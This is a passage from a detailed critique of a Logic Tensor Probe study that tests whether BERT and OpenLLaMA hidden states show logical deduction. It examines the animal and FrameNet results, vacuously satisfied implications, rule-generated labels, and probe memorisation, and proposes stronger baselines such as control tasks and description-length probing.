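It is also unclear how the probe obtains the six vectors in φ9, since training involves single statements and one query per role. Suppose the object query from the earlier example gave "carnivorous" the same score as "Shepherd" and every other word 0. Each would get a weight of about 0.45, so the object vector would blend breed and diet. Manigrasso and colleagues report that the probe extracts all the components in one pass and that the subscripts show which clause each comes from, but the paper doesn't explain how the queries separate the clauses.

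The printed formula has some smaller irregularities. It lists *act₂* among its variables, but no predicate uses it, so φ9 never checks the second verb. The macroclass label *q* is missing from the ∀Diag list. The subject and object share the role label *l*, although they need different values if *l* specifies the role, as the paper states. These are probably notation errors, but anyone reproducing the experiment would have to decide how to resolve them.

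### One probe for each layer

Manigrasso and colleagues train a separate probe for each layer, with new queries, key and value maps, and predicate networks. Each layer's score therefore reflects the best reading its own probe learned, and the object vector at layer 8 may come from different tokens than the one at layer 24.

BERT-large is the uncased version, which ignores capital letters. OpenLLaMA-7b is compressed to 4 bits, so each weight is stored as one of 16 levels. Its checkpoint name, open-llama-7b-open-instruct-GPTQ, indicates that it was also fine-tuned to follow instructions. Its hidden states could therefore differ somewhat from those of the original OpenLLaMA.

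The animal probes train for 100 epochs, or passes through the data, at a learning rate of 0.00001. They train in batches of 128 sentences, for about 4,700 updates in total. The probes for the other dataset, FrameNet, train for 15 epochs at a learning rate 100 times higher, 0.001. Each experiment ran on a single graphics card, so the method needs little compute once the hidden states are available.

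### The FrameNet version

FrameNet is a lexical database of English that describes word meanings through frames. A frame represents a type of situation, object or event, along with its participants and props, called frame elements. *FrameNet II*, the project's handbook (Ruppenhofer, Ellsworth and colleagues, 2016), gives the example of Apply_heat, whose elements include a Cook, some Food and a Heating_instrument. In "Matilde fried the catfish in a heavy iron skillet", the word "fried" evokes the frame, and Matilde, the catfish and the skillet fill those three elements. The database has more than 1,000 frames and more than 200,000 annotated sentences.

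Frames also have relations to one another. Manigrasso and colleagues use four of these to determine which frames a sentence implies.

| Relation | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Inheritance | One frame is a more specific version of another | Temporary_stay inherits from Residence |
| Using | One frame presupposes another | Colonization presupposes Residence |
| Subframe | One frame is part of another | Arrest is part of Criminal_process |
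| Perspective_on | One frame presents a neutral frame from a particular side | Hiring is a perspective on Employment_start |

The relations form a directed graph. If a path leads from one frame to another, Manigrasso and colleagues treat the second as inferable from the first. They call the frame that annotators marked in the sentence "explicit" and the frame at the end of the path "implicit".

They keep an implicit frame only if it can be inferred from five to ten other frames that each have at least 100 annotated sentences. The minimum of five makes the probe less likely to learn some other property that the explicit frames share. The maximum of ten removes frames so general that almost anything implies them.

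The resulting list has 20 implicit frames and 126 implications, such as Vehicle → Artifact and Hostile_encounter → Emotions. Locale seems to break the rule, since it has only four explicit frames.

The labels for implicit frames come from this list. If a sentence has the explicit frame Hostile_encounter, it also gets the implicit label Emotions, and no annotator checks whether the sentence implies an emotion. Each implicit label therefore applies exactly when at least one of its listed explicit frames is present. Some implicit frames share the same list. For example, Being_located, Boundary and Bounded_entity all follow from the same five explicit frames, so their labels agree on every sentence. Because of these duplicates, the 20 implicit frames provide only 12 distinct sets of labels.

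The probe's attention step now produces one vector for each frame element that a sentence could mention, instead of the subject, action and object vectors. Each frame and each frame element also becomes a predicate. One sentence can evoke several frames, so the truth values of these predicates can't be forced to sum to one like those of the breeds.

The probe is trained on labels for both explicit and implicit frames. Only the implications are new at test time, when the probe scores formulas of the form "explicit frame → implicit frame" and "frame element → frame". A probe that has learned both sets of labels well will satisfy these implications automatically, because the labels are consistent with them.

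### What the design takes for granted

A Logic Tensor Probe can detect only the concepts for which the analyst has written predicates. Suppose a model groups animals into pets, livestock and wild animals and has no distinct representation of carnivores. The macroclass network would then have to reconstruct "carnivore" from other information, and a low score might reflect the choice of predicate more than information missing from the model. The Othello probes had the same problem when they classified pieces as black or white.

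Such a mismatch is more likely with FrameNet, because linguists designed its categories to describe English vocabulary. Osswald and Van Valin examined its treatment of verbs of cutting and separation and found that it does not define frames and their relations entirely systematically. A language model might represent the situations in a sentence quite well without dividing them up as FrameNet does.

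The attention step is meant to isolate each role by taking a weighted average over tokens, which works best if the subject and object are at different positions. All the roles appear to share one value map, so two queries that select the same token retrieve the same vector, and the predicate networks then have to separate the subject from the object.

*Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) takes a different approach, which allows for several roles within a single vector. It uses an idea that Smolensky introduced in 1990, in which each role has a vector $r_i$, the thing that fills it has a vector $f_i$, and their outer product $r_i f_i^{\top}$ binds the two. A sum of such products can represent a whole structure:

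$$B=\sum_i r_i f_i^{\top}.$$

If the role vectors have length one and are at right angles, multiplying $r_i^{\top}$ by $B$ recovers the filler $f_i^{\top}$. For Gordon's sentence, the subject vector would retrieve Gordon and the object vector German Shepherd, even if one token held both. The 2026 paper trains probes of this kind to read board positions from OthelloGPT, a transformer trained on Othello games. If language models bind roles like this, the Logic Tensor Probe's attention could find the right token and still not separate the roles that token holds.

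The method also depends on translating sentences into formulas correctly. "German Shepherd is a Carnivore" expresses a general rule about all German Shepherds, but the animal knowledge base labels the sentence's parts and represents it in the same way as a statement about a single animal. The knowledge base therefore contains no formula for the rule that would justify the conclusion about Gordon.

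The translation can miss negation. "Gordon is not a German Shepherd" has the same subject and object as the original sentence, so unless isOfAction treats "is not" as a different verb from "is", φ8 could score highly on both, although they contradict each other. The training statements described in the paper include no sentences with "not", so there is little reason to expect the probe to separate them.

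The arrow in the FrameNet formulas represents a path through the database, which may not be an entailment. According to Framester, a linked-data resource that incorporates FrameNet, an instance of a more specific frame usually implies an instance of the more general one, but it is difficult to generalise across all the relations. Inheritance gives the clearest cases. For example, every theft is a crime. Attack → Emotions is much weaker. "The troops attacked at dawn" mentions nobody's feelings, so a probe that finds no emotion in the hidden states is arguably correct, but this result counts as a failure under the implication.

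## What the WordNet and FrameNet experiments found

Manigrasso and colleagues scored every formula at a range of layers in BERT and OpenLLaMA and reported the best layer for each. For comparison, they trained some probes on real hidden states with shuffled labels, so a sentence about a cheetah might be labeled "saiga", and others on random numbers in place of hidden states. A probe that does no better than these baselines has not detected anything relevant in the hidden states. The real probes beat the baselines on both datasets, by wide margins on most of the animal formulas and by narrow ones on the FrameNet rules.

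### Scores on the animal sentences

For every formula, the best layer was 8 in BERT and 24 in OpenLLaMA. The published table includes random-feature scores only for OpenLLaMA.

| Formula | BERT | BERT, shuffled labels | OpenLLaMA | OpenLLaMA, shuffled labels | OpenLLaMA, random features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| isOfName | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| isOfAction | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
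| isOfClass | 0.67 | 0.00 | 0.79 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| isOfMacroclass | 0.92 | 0.19 | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| livesInHabitat | 0.74 | 0.12 | 0.97 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| φ8 (name, verb, breed) | 0.66 | 0.00 | 0.74 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| φ9 (φ8 plus broader group) | 0.65 | 0.00 | 0.74 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| φ10 (φ8 plus habitat) | 0.58 | 0.00 | 0.73 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Each score is an average over runs that differed only in the probe's initial weights. Most scores varied by 0.05 or less between runs, but OpenLLaMA's score for breeds had a standard deviation of 0.11.

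The baselines depend heavily on the number of labels. Guessing among 753 breeds or 271 names almost never works, so those baselines are zero. The example sentences use only two verb phrases, "is a" and "lives in", and a probe that always picks the more common one will usually be right. A score of 0.99 for verbs is therefore less impressive than 0.79 for breeds.

The zeros beside φ8, φ9 and φ10 follow from the zeros for names and breeds, which are parts of all three formulas, so the gap between 0.74 and 0.00 shows only that the hidden states contain the names and breeds. The difference between φ9 and φ8 is a better measure of what the conclusion adds, and it is 0.01 in BERT and zero in OpenLLaMA.

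Because the probe never trained on the conjunctions, Manigrasso and colleagues attribute its success on them to the logical consistency of its predictions and, by extension, of the model's hidden states. They also claim they can determine when a language model deduces something that a sentence implies but doesn't state. However, they caution that success is not always proof of reasoning, and add that careful use of the probes could rule out other explanations.

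### The input already contains the conclusion

The test sentence "Kobe is a cheetah and Kobe is a carnivore" states the conclusion, as does the longer sentence about Gordon. The researchers made the deduction when they built the test set, so isOfMacroclass only has to recognise the word "carnivore".

A high score on φ9 is no evidence that a language model can deduce anything about diets, because a simple program that can't do so could still extract everything φ9 checks. Suppose the program has a list of words for animals and a list of words for broader groups, with nothing to connect the two. From "Kobe is a cheetah and Kobe is a carnivore" it could extract the name, the verb, the species and the group. It could do the same with "Kobe is a cheetah and Kobe is a herbivore" if the labels followed the wording of the sentence.

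The separate score for isOfMacroclass has the same problem. The paper's example test sentences for broader groups name the group, as in "Kobe is a carnivore". The 0.92 and 0.99 in the table are therefore most naturally read as scores for recognising one of eight words or phrases, and they are little evidence of whether the hidden state for "cheetah" contains "carnivore".

Manigrasso and colleagues argue in their introduction that a satisfied formula is informative because no predicate was explicitly trained to map "Gordon" to "dog". No predicate was trained to do this, but the test doesn't require it either. The test sentences are new mostly because they pair a familiar name with a familiar category in a new way, and no predicate checks the pairing.

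Beating the shuffled-label baseline doesn't remove this difficulty. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode in Language Model* (2026) describes probes trained to distinguish tasks involving deduction, induction (generalising from cases) and abduction (inferring a likely explanation). Accuracy started near chance in the early layers and reached 100% at layer 32 of 41. A permutation test, which compares the result with results under shuffled labels, gave a *p*-value below 0.0002. Yet differences in task format explained the separation entirely, and the model's reasoning behaviour didn't vary between the three kinds of task. Shuffling breaks the labels' connection with every property of the input, including format, so a probe that beats this baseline may have found a different property from the one the researchers had in mind. In the animal experiment, that property could be the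 wording of the sentence.

### Multiplying the parts

If φ9 tested something beyond its parts, its score might differ from an estimate based on its separate predicates. The simplest estimate is the product of their scores. For φ8 in OpenLLaMA, this is 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.79 ≈ 0.77, compared with a reported score of 0.74. φ9 adds a second name and the group, each with a score of 0.99, which lowers the estimate to 0.76.

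This is only a rough guide, mainly because the scores are strict averages, which don't multiply even when errors on different predicates are independent. It also leaves out isSubject and isObject, whose scores aren't in the table, and assumes that "and" is multiplication.

A different estimate takes the strict average into account. It assumes that every truth degree is 0 or 1, which makes the score one minus the square root of the fraction of sentences that fail. BERT's score of 0.67 for breeds then corresponds to failure on about 11% of sentences (0.33² ≈ 0.109), and its 0.74 for habitats to about 7%. If these failures and the few on names and verbs are all independent, about 17% of sentences fail at least one part of φ10, and the expected score is 1 − √0.17, or about 0.59. The same calculation gives the last column below.

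| | Reported score | Product of the parts | Estimate with the strict average |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, φ8 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| BERT, φ9 | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| BERT, φ10 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| OpenLLaMA, φ8 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| OpenLLaMA, φ9 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| OpenLLaMA, φ10 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.79 |

For BERT, the estimate with the strict average is within about 0.01 of every reported score. For OpenLLaMA, the plain product is closer. The strict-average estimate is 0.05 or 0.06 too high there, which is well within the variation of the breed score that mostly determines it. Real truth degrees are not all 0 or 1, so the close match for BERT may be partly luck. Still, the scores for single predicates are enough to explain the scores for the conjunctions, without supposing that the model or the probe inferred one part from another.

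A conjunction that scored above these estimates wouldn't have shown a deduction either. Some sentences are harder than others, perhaps because the model splits a rare breed name into many tokens, so failures on several predicates could occur in the same sentences.

### Scores on the FrameNet sentences

The FrameNet experiment comes closer to testing inference, because the implicit frames don't have to appear in the sentence. Its results include F1 scores as well as satisfaction scores. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the probe's positive answers that are right) and recall (the share of the real cases it finds). The best layer is in brackets.

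| | BERT | BERT, shuffled labels | OpenLLaMA | OpenLLaMA, shuffled labels | OpenLLaMA, random features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frame elements, satisfaction | 0.77 (8) | 0.63 | 0.75 (4) | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Explicit frames, satisfaction | 0.82 (8) | 0.46 | 0.80 (8) | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| Explicit frames, F1 | 0.76 (8) | 0.06 | 0.73 (8) | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Implicit frames, satisfaction | 0.72 (8) | 0.46 | 0.71 (8) | 0.50 | 0.45 |
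| Implicit frames, F1 | 0.82 (8) | 0.41 | 0.80 (8) | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| Element → frame, satisfaction | 0.98 (12) | 0.95 | 0.98 (12) | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Explicit → implicit frame, satisfaction | 0.96 (12) | 0.90 | 0.96 (8) | 0.89 | 0.94 |

The last two rows show the rules that appear only at test time. Manigrasso and colleagues call the lead over the baselines on these rules modest but significant. The standard deviations are 0.01 or less, so the lead probably doesn't depend on the probe's initial weights, but these deviations don't measure how much the scores would vary with a different sample of sentences.

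The probe has a higher F1 for implicit frames than for explicit ones, even though the implicit frames are deduced from the explicit ones. This may be because different explicit frames can imply the same implicit frame. Buildings and Roadways both imply Being_located, for example, so a probe that mistakes a building for a road still gets the implicit frame right. Implicit frames are also more common, since each one applies whenever any frame that implies it is present, and this makes a high F1 easier to reach.

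### Why rules about rare frames score so high

A score of 0.96 for a rule is less impressive than it looks, because an implication scores high even by chance. If a probe's outputs for A and B were independent coin flips, A → B would fail only when A came up true and B false. This would happen a quarter of the time, so the rule would hold 75% of the time, a figure Manigrasso and colleagues also mention.

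The measured baselines are far above 0.75, at 0.89 to 0.94 for the rules between frames, and the rarity of the frames probably explains why. With $a$ for the truth degree of the explicit frame and $b$ for that of the implicit one, the rule's truth degree is

$$1-a+ab \;\ge\; 1-a,$$

because $ab$ can't be negative. A probe that has learned only that attacks are rare, and gives Attack a truth degree of 0.05 on every sentence, scores at least 0.95 on Attack → Emotions. Its output for Emotions hardly matters. Logicians call an implication vacuously true when it holds only because its premise is false.

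The size of the effect depends on how rare the frames are. The published list of rules has 31 different explicit frames. If each test sentence contained exactly one of them, and all were equally common, each would appear in about 3% of sentences. (The baselines fit this guess. A classifier that answered "yes" to every explicit frame on every sentence would then have an F1 of 0.06, which is what the shuffled-label probe for BERT scored.)

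A probe could recognise every explicit frame perfectly but always give the implicit frames a truth degree of 0. It would break each rule every time the rule applied, yet each rule would still hold on 30 of every 31 sentences, so the plain average would be 0.97. The strict average would be lower, but still 0.82.

Under the same assumptions, a rule could score 0.96 even if its truth degree were much lower in the sentences where the premise is true. With the strict average, a score of 0.96 means that the squared distance from full truth averages 0.0016 over all sentences. If all of that distance came from the 1 in 31 sentences where the premise is true, the typical truth degree in those sentences would be only about 0.78.

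The problem is older than the Logic Tensor Probe. In *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Implications*, van Krieken, Acar and van Harmelen (2020) compare two people who have each seen one white raven. The first has also seen a thousand black ravens, and the second has also seen a thousand non-black objects that aren't ravens. The rule "all ravens are black" gets the same truth degree in both cases (0.97 with the strict average at $p=2$), although the second person has never seen a black raven.

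Training can make this worse. He, Dai and Li (2022), in *Reduced Implication-bias Logic Loss for Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, trained a small network to predict the colours and shapes of objects. They added the rule that blue objects are circles, using the same Reichenbach implication as the Logic Tensor Probe. The network had predicted colours correctly before, but after training with the rule it satisfied the rule by classifying nothing as blue. When they reversed the rule to "circles are blue", the network also got shapes wrong, even though the training data included the correct shapes. Most objects were neither blue nor circular, and each contributed a small gradient that lowered the premise's truth value. The Logic Tensor Probe doesn't train on rules, but its test scores still treat a rule as fully satisfied whenever its premise is false.

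The usual remedy is to score a rule only where its premise holds. *A Logic-Driven Framework for Consistency of Neural Models* (Li, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) defines a global violation rate, the share of all examples that break a rule, and a conditional violation rate, the share that break it among examples where a premise holds. The paper reports both rates for models that predict whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it, or does neither. One rule was that if P contradicts H, then H contradicts P. A BERT model broke this rule on 18% of all sentence pairs, but on about 60% of the pairs where it predicted a contradiction in at least one direction. The global rate was low largely because it included pairs where the model predicted no contradiction in either direction.

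Manigrasso and colleagues report no conditional score for the frame rules, though they could calculate one from the truth degrees the probe already produces.

### Rules that generated their own labels

Even a conditional score would have limited meaning here, because the rules generated the labels for the implicit frames. A probe that assigns these labels correctly satisfies the rules whether or not the language model connects the frames.

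When predictions are yes-or-no, every rule violation includes at least one classification error. For example, the probe breaks the rule Attack → Emotions only when it predicts Attack but not Emotions. If the sentence is labelled Attack, it is also labelled Emotions, so the probe has missed Emotions. If the sentence is not labelled Attack, the probe's Attack prediction is false. The violation rate therefore can't exceed the rate of false Attack predictions plus the rate of missed Emotions labels. The consistency score can show how the errors coincide, but high consistency follows from accurate classification.

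The name "Emotions" also suggests more than the label contains. In the training data, sentences have this label if they contain any of six explicit frames: Purpose, Desiring, Attack, Hostile_encounter, Project and Desirability. The probe could therefore learn the label perfectly from a language model that represents attacks and projects but not emotions.

Consistency is more informative on unlabelled inputs, because the classifier hasn't been trained to answer those consistently. Li and colleagues tested a BERT model that had an F-score of about 90% on its own test data. They gave it unlabelled sets of three sentences and selected those where the model predicted that P entails H and H contradicts Z. Together these imply that P contradicts Z, but the model didn't predict that in about 46% of these cases. The frame rules could be used for a similar test on implications that played no part in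 generating the training labels.

### Two predictions about order

The layers where the scores peak might still reveal a deduction if the conclusion appeared deeper in the network than the premise. Manigrasso and colleagues made one prediction about this order for the animals and relied on another when interpreting the FrameNet results.

| | Order expected from deduction | Best layers in BERT | Best layers in OpenLLaMA |
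|---|---|---|---|
| Breed and broader group | Breed deeper than group | 8 and 8 | 24 and 24 |
| Explicit and implicit frame (F1) | Implicit frame deeper than explicit | 8 and 8 | 8 and 8 |

The first expectation places the conclusion before the premise, while the second places it after. One could defend the first, for example by arguing that models recognise general categories before specific ones, but that would be a claim about categorisation, not deduction. If either order can count as a sign of deduction, a difference in depth is weak evidence of it unless the direction was predicted beforehand.

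Neither difference appeared. For the animals, Manigrasso and colleagues don't comment on the missing order between breed and group. They conclude that deeper layers generally did better on complex predicates, citing OpenLLaMA's layer 24. But names and verbs, the simplest predicates, also peak at layer 24, and in BERT everything peaks at layer 8. The animal information is easiest to decode at different layers in the two models, and neither model's best layers show a link between depth and complexity.

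For FrameNet, Manigrasso and colleagues found that explicit and implicit frames peak together. They argue that, on average, the models therefore don't infer the implicit frames from the explicit ones, as they would in deductive reasoning. The models seem to reach both at the same time. This result counts against the hypothesis the method was built to test.

The evidence against stepwise deduction is weak, though, again because of the labels. An implicit label is a list of explicit frames, so a probe that can recognise those frames at a given layer can also learn the implicit label there. The two curves should therefore peak at about the same depth if the model never infers anything. They could also do so if the model infers the implicit frame several layers later, because the probe can already work out the label at the earlier layer. The same problem makes the high rule scores poor evidence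 for stepwise deduction.

The resolution of the curves may also be too low. The best layers in the results and the marked layers on the plots are all multiples of four. If Manigrasso and colleagues measured only those layers, they would have missed any sequence of steps that took place within three or four layers.

In BERT, the frames are easiest to recognise at layer 8, but the rules between frames score highest at layer 12. This is weak evidence that the inference happens later, because a rule's score can also rise when its premise becomes harder to recognise. For example, if Attack has a truth degree of 0.9 and Emotions 0.8, the rule from Attack to Emotions scores 1 − 0.9 + (0.9 × 0.8) = 0.82. If Attack falls to 0.6 at a deeper layer and Emotions stays the same, the score rises to 0.88. The plotted scores for these rules also stay within a few hundredths of each other across all of BERT's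 layers, so the position of the peak depends on very small differences.

A clearer test of stepwise order needs problems in which the conclusion depends on the premises given, unlike the animal dataset, where a German Shepherd is a carnivore in every sentence. *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) studies transformers that solve such problems. A logic solver determined which statements were provable in each problem, and a linear probe that needed no training tested whether the hidden states at each token contained this information. In models with more layers, the provability of intermediate steps was easier to decode across the whole problem statement. The paper interprets this as a trace of forward chaining, a procedure that repeatedly applies rules to known facts and adds the results to those facts.

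### Later models and later uses

Both language models, BERT (2019) and OpenLLaMA (2023), were small and are now old. Failing to find stepwise deduction in them would be weak evidence about the much larger models released since, and a positive result would need to be replicated.

No later study seems to have applied the Logic Tensor Probe to a newer model. The survey *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues, 2025) describes the method without testing it. It presents the probe as a way to assess logical consistency by encoding first-order constraints. This description fits the general idea better than it fits the published experiments, which trained the probe only on labelled facts.

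Research on newer models has used simpler probes. *Logical subspace in LLMs* (2026) applies linear probes to Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-12B using syllogisms, which are short arguments that draw a conclusion from two general premises. Logical features became easier to decode with depth, and accuracy was nearly perfect by layer 21 in Qwen and layer 24 in Gemma. The paper also identifies a small part of the hidden state that is enough to preserve performance on the syllogisms, including ones with made-up words. Unlike the animal sentences, these remove associations that a model could have learned, such as between German Shepherds and meat.

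## Whether the model or the probe does the reasoning

When a probe gives Carnivore(gordon) a high truth degree for "Gordon is a German Shepherd", the rule behind that answer may come from the probe's training labels rather than the language model. This concern is greater for the Logic Tensor Probe, because Logic Tensor Networks can draw conclusions of their own. Manigrasso and colleagues present this as a feature. Their probe makes deductions from basic assertions, and they track whether the language model makes the same ones. In *On the Capabilities of Logic Tensor Networks for Deductive Reasoning*, Bianchi and Hitzler (2019) measured how well these networks deduce without a language model. They gave a network a taxonomy of 25 categories, each linked to the one directly above it, and three rules, including the rule that a subclass of a subclass is also a subclass. The network had an F1 of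 0.51 on the part of the taxonomy it had to infer, compared with 0.17 for random guessing. It correctly inferred that cats are animals, but it also inferred that cats are birds.

In a second experiment, the network received rules connecting parents to ancestors and 22 parent relations among 17 people, but no facts about ancestors. Its F1 was 0.77 for all ancestor relations and 0.62 for those spanning more than one generation.

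Bianchi and Hitzler supplied the rules as axioms, whereas the published Logic Tensor Probe was trained only on labelled facts, so it would have had to learn any rule from examples. But adding "German Shepherds are carnivores" to the probe's knowledge base would give it the missing premise.

### Where the probe could store the rule

A table assigning each of 753 breeds to one of eight groups takes three bits per breed, or 2,259 bits in total. The probe can store far more than that. If its key and value maps keep the width of the hidden state, they alone have about 2.1 million weights for BERT and 33.6 million for OpenLLaMA. The attention step can find the token in the sentence that reveals the label, and the MLPs can map that token's vector to a group. The trainable class vectors that the paper mentions would give the probe another place to store what it learns about each label.

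Replacing the MLPs with linear layers wouldn't stop the probes from memorising which group each breed belongs to. Suppose each breed had a single fixed vector, with 1,024 numbers as in BERT, and none of the 753 vectors was a weighted sum of the others. A linear map could then reproduce any assignment of breeds to groups, including an incorrect one. Hidden states vary from sentence to sentence, which makes memorising harder, but OpenLLaMA's vectors have 4,096 numbers, which gives a linear probe even more parameters to memorise with.

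The published probe had little need to learn this table, because its training sentences for groups name the group. The risk that the probe learns the table is greater in the experiment that would test the deduction, where the probe trains on "Gordon is a German Shepherd" with the label "carnivore". That sentence doesn't contain the label, so learning the table would help the probe predict it.

### Control tasks and selectivity

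Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe can learn on its own. A control task gives each word type a random label and keeps that label wherever the word appears. The language model can't have learned these labels, so a probe that gets them right has memorised them. A good probe is selective, meaning that it does well on the real task and badly on the control task:

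$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy}_{\text{real}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{control}}.$$

For the animal data, a researcher would randomly assign each breed to one of the eight groups, so German Shepherds might count as rodents in every sentence. If a probe scored 0.95 on the real groups and 0.90 on the random ones, its selectivity would be only 0.05, and it could have achieved nearly all of its success by memorising. A smaller probe that scored 0.90 and 0.30 would be slightly less accurate, but its results would be much better evidence about the model.

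Hewitt and Liang tested probes on ELMo, an earlier language model, and found that popular probe designs were not selective. Dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, didn't make MLP probes more selective, but other ways of constraining them did. Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. Probes on ELMo's first layer identified parts of speech slightly more accurately than probes on its second layer, but the second-layer probes were substantially more selective. Comparing layers by raw accuracy could therefore point to the wrong layer.

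A high control score shows only that the probe could have memorised the real labels. If the hidden states already separate carnivores from everything else, even a very large probe may learn to use that separation because it is easier than memorising.

### Counting the bits

Accuracy at the end of training ignores how many examples the probe needed to get there. Minimum description length probing, which Voita and Titov introduced in 2020, counts that effort. Imagine sending someone the labels for a list of sentences when they already have the hidden states. You send the first block of labels in full, and both of you train the same probe on it. From then on, you only need to send what the probe fails to predict, and you both retrain it after each block. The total length in bits is

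$$L = t_1\log_2 K \;-\; \sum_{i=1}^{S-1}\log_2 p_{\theta_i}\!\left(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\mid h_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\right),$$

where $K$ is the number of possible labels, $S$ is the number of blocks, $t_i$ is the number of labels sent by the end of block $i$, and $\theta_i$ stands for the probe's weights after training on those labels. A label that the probe predicts with certainty costs nothing, and one to which it gives a probability of 1/8 costs three bits.

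Suppose each breed appears in four sentences and the eight groups are equally common. Each label then takes three bits, so sending all 3,012 without a probe takes 9,036 bits. With an ideal memorising probe, only the first label for each breed takes three bits and the rest take none, for a total of 2,259. If the hidden states mark carnivores in the same way for every breed, a probe might find the pattern after 50 breeds, for a total of about 150 bits. Both probes would reach perfect accuracy on familiar breeds, but their description lengths would differ by a factor of 15.

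### The objection from information theory

Pimentel and colleagues raised a more basic objection in 2020. A frozen model computes its hidden state $H_\ell$ from the sentence $X$ and nothing else, so the hidden state can't hold more information about a label $Z$ than the sentence does:

$$I(Z;H_\ell)\;\le\;I(Z;X).$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The result is called the data processing inequality. On this view, asking how much information a layer contains about carnivores is misguided, because no layer can contain more than the raw text. Contrary to the advice to keep probes small, Pimentel and colleagues also concluded that researchers should use the best-performing probe they can find, since a weaker one only underestimates the information.

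We learn very little from the inequality in Gordon's case. The breed determines the group, so the sentence already contains all the information about the group, and so does any layer from which the breed can be recovered. Mutual information is calculated using the true relation between breeds and groups, so a model that had never learned what kind of animal a German Shepherd is would have the same mutual information as one that had, provided the breed can be recovered from both.

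The usual reply is that probing should measure how easy information is to extract. In a valid deduction, the premises already settle the conclusion, so a network that draws the conclusion adds no information about it, but it does leave less work for later layers. One can measure this by asking what a limited family of probes $\mathcal{V}$ can extract:

$$I_{\mathcal V}(H_\ell\to Z)=H_{\mathcal V}(Z)-H_{\mathcal V}(Z\mid H_\ell).$$

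The first term is the lowest average loss, in bits per label, that any probe in the family can achieve without the hidden state as input, and the second is the lowest average loss with it. Unlike mutual information, this quantity can rise from one layer to the next.

I find the reply convincing for deduction, but what counts as "easy" depends on the family of probes, and no family is neutral. A linear probe will miss a group that the model encodes in a curved pattern, while a large MLP will learn the table of breeds itself. Reporting results for several probe sizes at least shows how much the conclusion depends on that choice.

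### Stronger baselines

Manigrasso and colleagues compared their probes with shuffled labels and random features, but neither comparison addresses memorisation. With shuffled labels, a German Shepherd might be a carnivore in one sentence and a rodent in the next, so the probe has no consistent pairing of words and labels to memorise. A control task keeps each word's arbitrary label fixed, so it can show the probe's capacity to memorise. The random features also seem to have contained no information about the words, since the probe given them scored 0.00 even on names.

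| Baseline | What the probe receives | What a clear lead over it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | Real hidden states, labels from other sentences | Guessing from how common the labels are |
| Random features | Vectors unrelated to the sentence | Guessing from how common the labels are |
| Control task | Real hidden states, one arbitrary group per breed | Memorising breeds as a full explanation |
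| Input embeddings | Word vectors from before the first layer | Word vectors without context as a full explanation |
| Untrained model | The same words, passed through layers with random weights | The architecture as a full explanation |

The last two baselines are the most important additions. Input embeddings identify the words "German" and "Shepherd", and the probe's attention can combine them. If a probe on these embeddings finds the group as well as one on layer 24, the layers in between have added nothing that the probe can detect. The model could still contain information about German Shepherds, because training also shapes the input embeddings and may already have placed "Shepherd" near "dog". An untrained copy of the model lacks this learned information but still passes on each word's identity and mixes it with its context.

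A baseline probe needs as much tuning as the main one. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) used linear probes to predict the positions of people and animals in drawn scenes from the features of DINOv3, a vision model. With a fixed penalty on large probe weights, the probes explained 88% of the variance with the trained model and 33% with an untrained copy. The fixed penalty put the untrained features at a disadvantage, and with a tuned penalty the untrained copy reached 66%.

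### What a linear readout implies

Kutluozen and colleagues argue that a linear probe's success doesn't show that the model itself organises its hidden states around the property being probed, though researchers often treat it as evidence of this. With enough random nonlinear features, a linear probe can approximate almost any smooth function of the input. In their simulation, a linear probe recovered a point's two coordinates almost perfectly from about 100 features of a small network, even when the network was untrained.

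They therefore also run the prediction backwards and ask how much of the representation the labels explain:

$$R^2_{\text{rev}} = 1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert f(x)-Wz(x)-\mu\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert f(x)-\mathbb{E}f\rVert^2}.$$

Here $f(x)$ is the representation, $z(x)$ is the vector of labels, and $W$ and $\mu$ give the best linear prediction of $f(x)$ from $z(x)$. In the simulation, with 1,024 features, the score was about 0.2 for the untrained network and 0.99 for one trained with a strong penalty on large weights. The coordinates could be decoded just as well from a network trained without the penalty, but it scored 0.78. DINOv3 scored 0.18, compared with 0.02 for its untrained copy, so the positions accounted for only a modest part of its representation.

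For the animals, $z$ would be the one-hot label for the group, and $R^2_{\text{rev}}$ would be the share of the variation in hidden states that lies between groups. This value could be low even if the model has the concept and uses it, because a language model has to represent much besides an animal's group. Kutluozen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure underweights properties that occupy a small part of the representation. They have also tested it only on vision models.

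Random baselines also matter for claims about the geometry of categories. Lee and colleagues describe a study by Park and colleagues of how language models represent hierarchies, which found that the vector for "animal" is almost at right angles to the difference between the vectors for "mammal" and "animal". But Golechha and Nandi observed that even random concepts can be nearly at right angles in a space with thousands of dimensions, so the angle alone is weak evidence of hierarchy.

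### When the probe finds the format

Even a selective probe can find a real property of the hidden states that isn't the one the researchers meant to find. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this problem and the need for care in correcting for it. This is the study mentioned earlier, in which probes separated three types of reasoning perfectly. The researchers tested the language model Qwen3-14B on 250 deductive problems from LogiQA 2.0, 250 inductive problems from ARC-Challenge and 250 abductive problems from αNLI.

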